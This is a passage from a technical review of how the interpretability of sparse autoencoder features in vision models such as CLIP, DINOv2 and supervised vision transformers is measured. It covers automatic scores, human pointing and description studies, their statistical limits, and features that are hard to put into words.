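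The comparison also used one average per autoencoder, across different vision models and sets of images. Two scores could disagree on those averages and still agree on which features of a single model are clearer. The study is good evidence that researchers can't swap one score for another, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, tracks human understanding.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared such measures directly with people in psychophysical experiments on methods for explaining machine-learning models. They found that the metrics computed without people did not reflect what mattered to people. Biessmann is also an author of the 2026 study, so the two results do not come from wholly separate groups.

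### Annotated attributes as a substitute for judges

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use labels that people have already provided. Their images come from CUB, where annotators recorded 312 attributes of birds such as "striped breast", and from COCO, with its everyday objects. They treat a feature as present in an image if its activation is above zero, and compare it with each attribute by the F1 score, where $P$ is the share of the feature's images that have the attribute and $R$ is the share of the attribute's images on which the feature is active:

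$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If an attribute applies to 100 images and a feature is active on 80, of which 60 have the attribute, then $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.60$ and $F_1 = 0.67$.

An autoencoder may split an attribute over several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match attributes to groups of up to three features. The program picks the best feature, sets aside the images that feature accounts for, and looks for another that fits the rest. An autoencoder with more features is more likely to produce a match by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

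A feature may still match an attribute only because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. For COCO's label "sports ball", the top images of one matched feature all related to tennis, but some showed no ball. To detect such cases, the team edited photographs with an image generator. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ only in one attribute, such as whether the breast is plain or spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes that differ only in whether one kind of object is present.

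The features matched to an attribute should switch on when an edit adds it and off when an edit removes it. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in the two cases, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 edits each turn a plain breast into a spotted one. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.55$. The features for "plain" switch off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.30$. The score is 0.85 out of a possible 2. For the everyday scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the highest possible score is 1.

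The edits are not perfect. In a blind recheck of 150 bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, the annotators rejected 10.7%. Features matched to attributes that should not have changed also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes.

Klotz and colleagues tested whether each score could distinguish trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations. For CLIP, the matching score and the TAPAScore were clearly lower without training, and the TAPAScore was close to zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. Pach and colleagues designed that score for single features, so averaging it may be unfair, but many people would average it to compare dictionaries.

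The two new scores also disagreed sometimes. They were positively correlated on the bird pictures, but on the everyday scenes their correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single ones. On CLIP, larger top-K dictionaries matched the bird attributes better up to 2,048 features but responded much worse to the edits, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder did best on the edited birds with its largest dictionaries, so the evidence for this advice comes mainly from CLIP.

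These scores are averages over attributes rather than features. With 312 attributes and at most three features matched to each, no more than 936 features can have a match. In a dictionary of 4,096, at least 77% of the features therefore have no effect on the score, whether or not they are meaningful. Like Network Dissection, the method works only with a fixed vocabulary, so it can't replace human judges for concepts outside that vocabulary.

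### Calibrating a score before relying on it

A researcher who wants to use an automatic score for DINO's features should first collect human answers on a random sample of them. The sample has to include unclear features, since a score that works on clear ones, such as branches and water, may fail on them. It also has to contain many more than two features. With 100 features, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.71.

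The human test needs hard negatives and a baseline without useful examples, or the score will be calibrated to an easier task than the one of interest. Noise in the human answers also limits the correlation. With 60 answers per concept and a true rate of 72%, a measured score has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the true rates vary between concepts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the share of the measured variance that is real is

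$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5.8^2} = 0.75$$

and even a perfect automatic score would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$ with the measured ones. A correlation of 0.8 would then be excellent.

Once she has the sample, the researcher doesn't have to choose between people and the program. Let $s_i$ be the automatic score of concept $i$, on the same scale as the human score $h_i$. If the program scores all $N$ concepts and people test a random $n$ of them, she can estimate the human average as

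$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

Suppose the program's average score is 91% over 3,000 clusters. On the 100 clusters that people also tested, the program averages 90% and people average 84%. Subtracting this 6-point difference from 91% gives a corrected estimate of 85%. If human scores vary between clusters with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 100 human scores alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points. If the difference between human and automatic scores has a standard deviation of only 6 points, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Reaching that with human scores alone would require testing 625 clusters. But if the automatic scores vary as much as the human scores and are uncorrelated with them, the combined estimate's standard error rises to about 2.1 points, and it would be better to use the human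 scores alone.

This makes an automatic score useful for averages long before it is accurate enough for single concepts. For a claim about one cluster, such as that no phrase conveys it, people still have to take the test. The correction also holds only for the model and the descriptions in the sample. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel write that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and a researcher who generates 50 descriptions for each concept and keeps the one with the highest automatic score is optimizing that score. Some of the descriptions she keeps will have scored highest because of the program's mistakes, so she needs new human answers for them.

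## Comparing models by pointing and free description

None of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested had learned from images alone, and participants could often find the right image by elimination. Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong image to eliminate. In one, participants click where they expect a feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

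Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two are supervised classifiers, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are about the same size as ViT-B. They call these four foundation models, meaning models trained on very large datasets as a starting point for many tasks. ViT-B scored higher than all four on both pointing and free description, and the team concluded that foundation models are generally harder for people to understand than supervised models of similar size.

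### The features and the explanation panel

The features came from top-K autoencoders trained on patch vectors from each model's last layer, or, for the supervised models, the last layer before the category scores. The team tested the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction on each of 559 ImageNet images. The contribution of feature $k$ is its activation $z_k$ multiplied by the rate at which the category's score $y$ changes with it:

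$$c_k = z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}$$

If a feature has an activation of 2, and raising that activation by one unit would add 0.5 to the score for "mud turtle", the feature's contribution is 1.0. The 1,677 trials per model covered 1,305 different features for ViT-B but only 545 for CLIP.

Participants learned about a feature from a panel with three parts: a synthetic image optimised to activate the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing which areas activate it. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes. The instructions warned participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object in the picture.

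The team recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They analysed 13,400 answers from the 377 people who got at least four of six practice trials right, passed all four attention checks and took a normal amount of time. Of these answers, 4,470 were descriptions, which leaves about 8,900 clicks. A shorter account of the pointing task, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports 228 participants, or about 40 per model. Each trial therefore got roughly one click, which is enough to compare models but not to judge a single feature.

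### Scoring a click

A raw heatmap value would not be comparable between features, because some are active in one small spot and others over half the image. Colin and colleagues therefore use ranks. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

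A click where the activation equals the mean scores 0.5, and a click where it is strongest scores 1. If the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th is halfway from the mean to the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th is halfway from the bottom to the mean, so it scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that a person who clicks at random would score 0.5 on average for any feature, but this is true only if the mean lies at the 50th percentile. A random click falls below the mean with probability $p_\mu$ and then scores 0.25 on average, and it falls above the mean with probability $1 - p_\mu$ and then scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore

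$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

or 0.40 in the example. The later version leaves out the claim and defines chance as a click at the mean. The true baseline still differs between features. For a feature active in a small spot, $p_\mu$ might be 0.9, and random clicks would average 0.30. This puts models with concentrated features at a disadvantage. ViT-B seems to be one of them, so the flaw probably doesn't explain its lead.

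### Scoring a description

For the second task, the team divided each model's features into ten bands by localizability and drew about 30 from each. Participants wrote a short description of each feature they saw and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A feature received two or three descriptions on average.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the feature's images. A program cuts a square of 96 by 96 pixels from each of the nine photographs, centred on the strongest point of the heatmap. CLIP turns the squares into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_9$ and the description into a vector $t$, and the score is their average similarity:

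$$P = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, v_i)$$

CLIP gives low similarity scores even to images and text that match well. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature averaged 0.19. The team scored descriptions on image crops to favor those that do more than name the object. For example, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored higher than "stingray" on crops but no higher on whole images.

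Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are. A sentence encoder turns $m$ descriptions into vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$A = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Suppose three people write "beak", "bird's beak" and "yellow". If the first two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third, agreement is the average, 0.5. People can agree on a wrong description, and one person can write a good description that nobody else thought of, so the two scores complement each other.

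Neither score measures whether a description is useful to someone else. In the describability test of Laina and colleagues, a second person had to pick out an image using only the words. Here only the writer used the description. Plausibility compares it only with images that strongly activate the feature, so the score doesn't drop if the description fits many other features equally well.

### The scores of the six models

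These are the median scores, except for confidence, which is an average. Localizability is multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
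| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Training on text did not clearly help. DINOv3 and CLIP nearly tied on pointing, people agreed slightly more about DINOv3's features, and SigLIP was near the bottom on most measures. Training on captions also did not seem to make features easy to put into words, since CLIP and SigLIP did not stand out on the description task.

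The small supervised model, ViT-S, scored less than one point higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing. Colin and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that every foundation model falls below the supervised baselines. The later version limits this claim to supervised models of the same size, which fits the table better, although ViT-S leads all four foundation models on plausibility and agreement.

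DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Its lead over ViT-B in confidence is only 0.07 on a five-point scale, so a few self-assured participants could account for it. Confidence was generally a poor guide to both plausibility (correlation 0.34) and agreement (0.30). A researcher who feels she understands DINOv2's features after looking through them therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

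The reported differences are significant (p < 0.001 for ViT-B against each foundation model), but the tests assume independent answers. Each participant gave about 39 clicks, and each model had its own group of about 40 people, so an unusually careful group would raise a model's score on all its features at once. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the p-values indicate.

### What goes with a higher score

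Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that the higher-scoring models share. They report these figures for accuracy and for agreement with human judgments of similarity, all in percent:

| Model | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy | Fine-grained similarity | Coarse-grained similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
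| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

The coarse-grained figures come from an odd-one-out task with objects from the THINGS collection. People see pictures of three objects, such as a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass, and pick the one least like the others. The figure is how often the model's vectors lead to the same choice. Guessing would match 33% of the time. The fine-grained figures come from NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about images that are much more alike.

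Localizability correlated significantly with coarse-grained similarity (0.84, p = 0.036) but not with fine-grained similarity (−0.41). It also did not correlate significantly with three measures of performance: ImageNet accuracy (−0.48), labelling each pixel of an image (−0.54) and telling which patches belong to the same object (0.12). The team concluded that people's ability to understand a model depends on whether it organises the world into the same broad categories as they do, and little on its performance.

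Six models are too few to support the first part of that conclusion, because the lack of a significant correlation in such a small sample doesn't show that there is no relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with either a strong trade-off between accuracy and being understood or a moderate positive relationship. The human scores correlated negatively with both ImageNet accuracy and pixel labelling in all six comparisons, and the strongest correlation, between pixel labelling and plausibility, was −0.77 (p = 0.072).

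The paper calls its figures Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the models, but they match Pearson correlations calculated from the table, and the shorter account labels them $r$. The Spearman correlation of localizability is 0.77 with coarse-grained similarity and −0.75 with ImageNet accuracy. With six models, a Spearman correlation needs a magnitude of at least 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither is significant. By this measure, the evidence that accuracy makes features harder to understand is about as strong as the evidence that human-like categories make them easier to understand.

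The best predictor was locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measure it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The index is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation. If a feature is equally active on $k$ pixels and inactive elsewhere, the ratio of the two norms is $\sqrt{k}$. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a feature active on a quarter of the image has an index of (224 − 112)/223 = 0.50, and one active on 1% has an index of 0.90.

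Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It makes sense that locality would matter, since people can see what to look at when a heatmap has one bright spot on a turtle's eye, but not when it glows over the whole turtle and the mud around it. But locality comes from the same RISE heatmaps that the team used to score the clicks and place the crops. If RISE produced clearer heatmaps for some models, all three scores could rise with locality even if the features didn't differ. Agreement is the least vulnerable to this problem because its formula doesn't use the heatmaps, although participants saw them.

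The Hoyer index also doesn't measure whether the active pixels are grouped together or scattered. The team therefore compressed the heatmaps as a second measure, since grouped activation compresses better. The correlations with all three human scores were in the expected direction, but only the correlation with agreement was significant (−0.88, p = 0.021).

The paper reports 33 correlations between the human scores and properties of the models, and seven have a p-value below 0.05. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for 33 tests. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models give little statistical power and that locality and coarse-grained similarity may vary together, so the data can't separate their effects.

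### Changing a model to test the explanation

Changing a property of one model and measuring the effect avoids some of these problems. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) did this with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on the NIGHTS judgments. In the study, 119 participants did the same pointing task.

| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
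|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 with further training | 95.5 | 77.0 | 86.8 |

The further training raised localizability by 15.6 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B in the six-model study. This is the best evidence so far that DINOv2's low score can be raised and that a model can score highly without category labels. The training relied on human judgments, however, so the resulting model no longer counts as purely self-supervised.

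Training on NIGHTS, the fine-grained measure, had a large effect, even though NIGHTS scores did not predict localizability in the six-model study. One possible reason is that the six models differ by only 4.3 points on NIGHTS, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Another is that the effect came from some other change the training caused. Colin and colleagues noticed that the features became much more local. Coarse-grained similarity may also have changed, but they did not report it.

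The training lowered ImageNet accuracy by seven points, and the features also looked visually less rich. Features that are easier to point at may carry less information, so the training may have made the model easier to understand partly by reducing what its features represent. The study had no description task, so it is unclear whether the new features are easier to put into words.

This study used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. It found no significant difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3, although their medians were 6.9 points apart. In the six-model study, ViT-B led DINOv3 by 6.4 points, and the difference was highly significant under the simpler tests used there. Applying the more careful analysis to all six models would show which differences in the ranking remain significant.

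### Are supervised features easier to understand?

Colin and colleagues checked several ways in which their method could have produced the ranking. The heatmaps are only estimates of where a feature is active, so they scored the same clicks again using HSIC, another method that finds important regions by altering parts of the image. They also trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random seed and repeated the analysis with only the features that had a counterpart in it, which they defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5. These are the localizability scores:

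| Model | Original | Scored with HSIC | Features found with both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |

With HSIC, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by only 1.4 points instead of 6.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The team describes the broad order as preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11). DINOv2 and SigLIP do stay at the bottom, but the claim that DINOv3 is harder to understand than a supervised model looks much weaker. Participants had learned the features from RISE heatmaps, so HSIC was bound to lower the scores, but it is not obvious why ViT-B's score should fall more than DINOv3's.

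The random seed affected the scores less. Only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a counterpart in a dictionary trained with a different seed, compared with 84% for DINOv2, but leaving out the features without a counterpart changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the most stable features and the lowest score, so unstable dictionaries don't explain why it scored lowest.

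The autoencoders also reconstructed some models' vectors better than others, accounting for about 72% of the variance for the two supervised models, 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that this difference cannot explain the results, because the supervised models scored highest despite having the poorest reconstructions. But poor reconstruction could have raised their scores. If the missing 28% of ViT-B's variance contains the parts that are hardest to understand, participants never saw them, whereas SigLIP's autoencoder would have turned more of such parts into features.

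The plausibility scores might have favored CLIP, since it scored the descriptions and was also one of the six models being compared. The team repeated the scoring with six other models that had learned from images and text. A supervised model always came first and SigLIP always came last, even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP, however, was the best of the foundation models in the original scoring but well below DINOv2 and DINOv3 when a model called BLIP did the scoring.

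All the scorers learned from captions, which mostly name objects, so a correct description of a texture may get a lower score than a correct name for an object. Changing the scorer can't remove this shared bias. Colin and colleagues point out that the scorer's biases are the same for all six models, but a bias towards object names would still favour a model with more features for objects, which may well be true of a network trained to recognise object categories.

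The choice of features is a more serious problem, and the paper does not list it as a limitation. All the tested features were important for predicting ImageNet labels. A supervised classifier's last layer is trained for this kind of task, so its most important features are likely to match categories that people have already named. DINOv2's last layer was trained for a different task, so the linear classifier has to predict the categories by combining whatever features that layer contains.

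The evidence suggests that the features used to classify a picture as "mud turtle" are easier to understand in ViT-B than in DINOv2. It doesn't show whether the same is true of randomly chosen features. Testing that would require choosing features at random, or by their importance for a task unrelated to categories, such as judging depth, and using pictures that none of the models were trained on.

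The study also doesn't show whether the same ranking of models holds at other layers. Colin and colleagues examined only the last layer because they were interested in foundation models, and people normally use the final output of those models. A supervised network's earlier layers are further from the labels, so its lead might shrink there.

The pointing task also allows a shortcut. A participant who has no idea what a feature responds to can click on the main object, and this will often be right for features that help to classify the picture. A similar shortcut worked in the earlier experiment with covered photographs. If supervised features lie on the main object more often than DINOv2's, the shortcut would help ViT-B more. The paper reports no trials without the explanation panel, which would have measured the shortcut's effect. A program could check this more easily, without participants,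 by placing artificial clicks on the main object in each picture and scoring them against the heatmaps.

### Evidence from other studies

No other group seems to have repeated the six-model experiment with people. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) themselves say that little work compares models, and they argue that whether people can understand a model must be measured by independent evaluators, not inferred. A few studies that used other methods are relevant to the result.

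Unlike the human ranking, the simulation scores of Chiaburu and colleagues put DINOv2 slightly ahead of SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer last. These scores are only weak evidence against the human ranking because a language model did the judging from captions, but they show that the advantage of supervised models does not appear with every method.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares DINOv2 with CLIP by linking image patches to the features of a language model's autoencoder and checking whether a concept is active on the right patches. DINOv2 was consistently more accurate than CLIP, whose vectors tend to summarise the whole image, but it was nearly nine points behind CLIP in the pointing task. Both results can be true because DINOv2's patch vectors may contain precise local information even if the features that matter most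 for ImageNet categories spread over the whole scene.

The broadest comparison is by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, who studied 162 models, including supervised, self-supervised and image–text ones. They recorded how similar each model finds every pair of 22,248 object photographs and approximated this table of similarities $S$ by

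$$S \approx W W^{\top}$$

where $W$ has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. To find out how widely models share a dimension, they matched it with its closest counterpart in each of the other models and averaged the similarity.

People then judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension had a meaning in common, an appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" in 78% of cases for the dimensions that models shared least, and in 4% for those they shared most. This method relies on subjective judgments of the strongest images, which Laina and colleagues had tried to replace, but the difference is very large.

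Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's training objective nor its performance explained which dimensions were shared, and that models with more of the shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments. Colin and colleagues' results agree on performance and human similarity. The finding on training objectives is harder to reconcile with a general advantage for supervised models. People find the shared dimensions easier to interpret, so supervised models should have more of them if they have such an advantage. The conflict is indirect, since the finding concerns how widely models share their dimensions and not how people rated each type of model. Supervised and self-supervised models could also share the broadest groupings of objects, which the 50 dimensions describe, but differ in the much finer ones found among an autoencoder's thousands of features.

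## Concepts that are hard to put into words

Sometimes several people try to describe a concept and none of their descriptions helps anyone else recognise it. The images may simply have nothing in common, and then better wording won't help. Or they may share something that people can see but rarely talk about, such as a kind of light or a position in the picture. A few more tests on the same concept can usually separate the possible causes:

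| Cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| The images have nothing in common | People do no better than their baseline, even with many examples and random negatives |
| The images share a property without a common name | People score well with examples, short descriptions by several writers fail, and a longer one works |
| The feature depends on a position or a relation | Descriptions of the active region fail, and moving or removing something elsewhere in the picture changes the activation |
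| The feature needs several properties at once | Each property alone also fits many wrong images, but the combination doesn't |
| The describer lacks the right vocabulary | Specialists' descriptions work for other specialists, while laypeople's descriptions fail |

The hardest thing to establish is that the images have nothing in common. In the 2020 study, the words "low quality photo" worked better than examples for some clusters, so people can overlook a shared property that is easy to state. Before concluding that the images share nothing, a researcher could repeat the test with examples and tell participants to compare light, sharpness and style as well as subject. A higher score would show that the images do have something in common.

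### Properties of the whole picture

A shared property is easy to miss when it doesn't belong to any object. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found hundreds of features in DINOv2 that seem to respond to such properties. The version they studied computes 261 vectors for each image: 256 for patches, one for the whole image, and four called registers, which belong to no particular place. They trained an archetypal autoencoder with 32,000 features on all of these vectors. Hundreds of the features were active only on registers, and the ones they inspected responded to things like motion blur, lighting, artistic style, wide-angle lens distortion, and caustics, the bright wavy lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool.

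Most of these properties have short names, but a describer who sees a blurred cyclist will probably write about the cyclist. The features also have no location, so nobody can map where they are active. Colin and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on patch vectors, so their human scores don't cover such features. Even 900 of these features would be less than 3% of the 32,000 in the dictionary.

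### Features that are active away from their subject

Some DINOv2 features depend on one part of the picture and are active in another. For several ImageNet categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, Fel and colleagues found that one of the three features most important to a classifier was active broadly across the picture but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The activation disappears when the animal does, so these are not simply background features. The team's RISE heatmaps, which mark the regions that the activation depends on, highlighted the animal.

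Take an idealised rabbit feature of this type and a picture divided into 16 squares. The rabbit fills four squares, where the activation is 0, and the other twelve have an activation of 10. How well a description does depends on the test:

| Description | Forced choice between whole pictures | Correlation with activation across the squares |
|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" | about 100% | −1 |
| "Background" | about 50% | 1 |
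| "The area around a rabbit" | about 100% | 1 |

Only "the area around a rabbit" is right, and neither test would single it out alone.

Heatmaps can mislead people in a similar way. MILAN shows its describer only the regions where a unit is active, which here would be grass and sky. The pointing task of Colin and colleagues used RISE heatmaps, which would make this feature look like an ordinary rabbit feature. A participant who clicked on the rabbit would score highly even though the feature is inactive there.

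Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 has learned a kind of negation, in which it marks patches as not being the rabbit in a picture that contains one. But the pattern could instead come from their autoencoder, which allows only about eight active features per vector. On the rabbit itself, these may all go to ears, fur and other parts. A general rabbit feature would then be active only in the surroundings, much as absorption can keep a tennis feature from activating on close-ups of rackets. "The area around a rabbit" would still describe the feature correctly in that case. Training a second autoencoder that allows more active features would help decide between the two explanations.

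### Borders, depth and position

Other features concern where one thing lies relative to another. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 features that contributed most when a linear model divided pictures into objects were all active along outlines, such as those of animal ears, towers or the spines of sea urchins. A describer working from small crops could name every ear and spine correctly but miss that the feature is active along their edges.

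For depth, they altered pictures in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant features reacted. The features fell into three rough groups:

- Features that reacted to warping, and to a filter that emphasises lines, seem to track perspective.
- Features that reacted mainly to a local blur that suppresses shadows seem to track shadows.
- Features that reacted to several kinds of blur seem to track sudden changes in the amount of detail.

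Many features responded to the altered pictures in mixed ways. Testing a name on these pictures still gives better evidence than looking only at the images that activate the feature most strongly, because the test could have contradicted the name. But the blur that suppresses shadows also removes some texture, so a feature named "shadow" may be responding partly to texture.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* looked for features that only one model uses, by training a shared dictionary of 6,144 features for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the times a feature is active, its firing entropy is

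$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\ln 3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i$$

A feature that all three models use equally often scores 1, and one that two models share equally scores 0.63. If 98% of a feature's activity comes from one model and 1% from each of the others, it scores 0.10. Few features scored below 0.2. Among these, the ones active only for DINOv2 included features for lines that converge on a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, ground that slopes uphill, the top face of a box and the brim of a dome. The researchers think that DINOv2's training encourages such features because the model has to match different crops of the same scene.

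All of these features can be described in a few words, although a system that looks for a single noun would miss them. The researchers chose the descriptions by looking at example images. A test with hard negatives could show whether "the brim of a dome" works better than "curved edge". A feature's absence in SigLIP also doesn't show that SigLIP lacks the information, because several other features might express it together.

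Position is easier to check. Fel and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at each patch position over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the result, which is low when the activation is concentrated in a few positions. The entropy is 8 bits for a feature equally active on all 256 patches and 4 bits for one active only on the 16 patches of the leftmost column. Most features had no preferred position, but three were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A feature for sky would also have fairly low entropy, because sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Turning the picture upside down would distinguish a sky feature from a position feature, because only the sky feature would move with the sky.

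### Combinations of properties

Like separate probes, a describer can miss a combination of properties, in this case by naming only half of it. Edited pictures can expose this. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on a wet street at night, 1 on a dry street at night, 1 on a wet street by day and 0 on a dry street by day. The interaction between the two properties is

$$I = A_{\text{wet, night}} - A_{\text{dry, night}} - A_{\text{wet, day}} + A_{\text{dry, day}} = 8 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 6$$

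An interaction near 0 would mean that each property adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Here the feature depends on both together, so neither "wet street" nor "street at night" is an adequate description. If the four activations were 8, 7, 7 and 0, the interaction would be −6, and "a street that is wet or dark" would be a better description.

Fel and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 normally represents concepts in combination. They propose that each patch vector is a sum of several blends, for instance one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. A patch showing a rabbit might then be mostly rabbit in the first blend, mostly brown in the second and mostly fluffy in the third, and a description would need to include all three. If they are right, an autoencoder that looks for single directions may split these groups awkwardly, and some features that are hard to describe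 could be the resulting fragments. They say their evidence is consistent with the idea but does not prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same results.

### Missing vocabulary

Someone who doesn't know the word "caustics" may call that feature "swimming pool" and miss the same light on the underside of a bridge. A specialist in optics would name it at once, but the name helps only readers who know it. To detect this problem, a researcher has to vary both the writer and the reader. In this invented example, laypeople and specialists both score 90% with example images, and these are their scores with descriptions:

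| | Lay readers | Specialist readers |
|---|---|---|
| Lay writers | 64% | 66% |
| Specialist writers | 58% | 89% |

Specialists scored 89% with each other's descriptions, which shows that the concept has a good name. Lay readers do well with examples, so they can see the property, and a plain explanation of the term should raise their 58% score. If specialists had scored only 66%, vocabulary would not be the main problem.

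This comparison would be unfair if specialists saw only pictures from their own field, because they might guess the answer from knowledge that isn't in the description. Giving them a description of a neighbouring feature as a control would measure that advantage.

### Models that place written words by meaning

Models trained on images alone can form groupings that people have no ready words for, but some of their groupings also seem to follow the meanings of words. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found that the two largest DINOv3 models arrange pictures of written words partly by what the words mean.

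The team printed 1,481 words and names, along with 80 invented words, on the same 96 photographs. Every word on a given photograph had the same typeface, size, colour and central position. Each picture also had a control with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. Let $f$ be the model's whole-image vector, $x_s \oplus w$ photograph $s$ with word $w$, and $x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s$ its control. The effect of the word is the average difference:

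$$\hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96} \sum_{s=1}^{96} \big[ f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s) \big]$$

The subtraction removes most of the photograph's effect. The team then subtracted the average over all 1,561 words, leaving only the differences between words, and compared words by cosine similarity.

For 60 countries, they checked whether the capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name. Guessing would succeed 0.6% of the time. They did the same for 150 synonyms and for 150 words that differ by one letter. These are some of the results, in percent:

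| Model | Capital | Synonym | One letter different |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| DINOv3-L | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 |
| DINOv3-H | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
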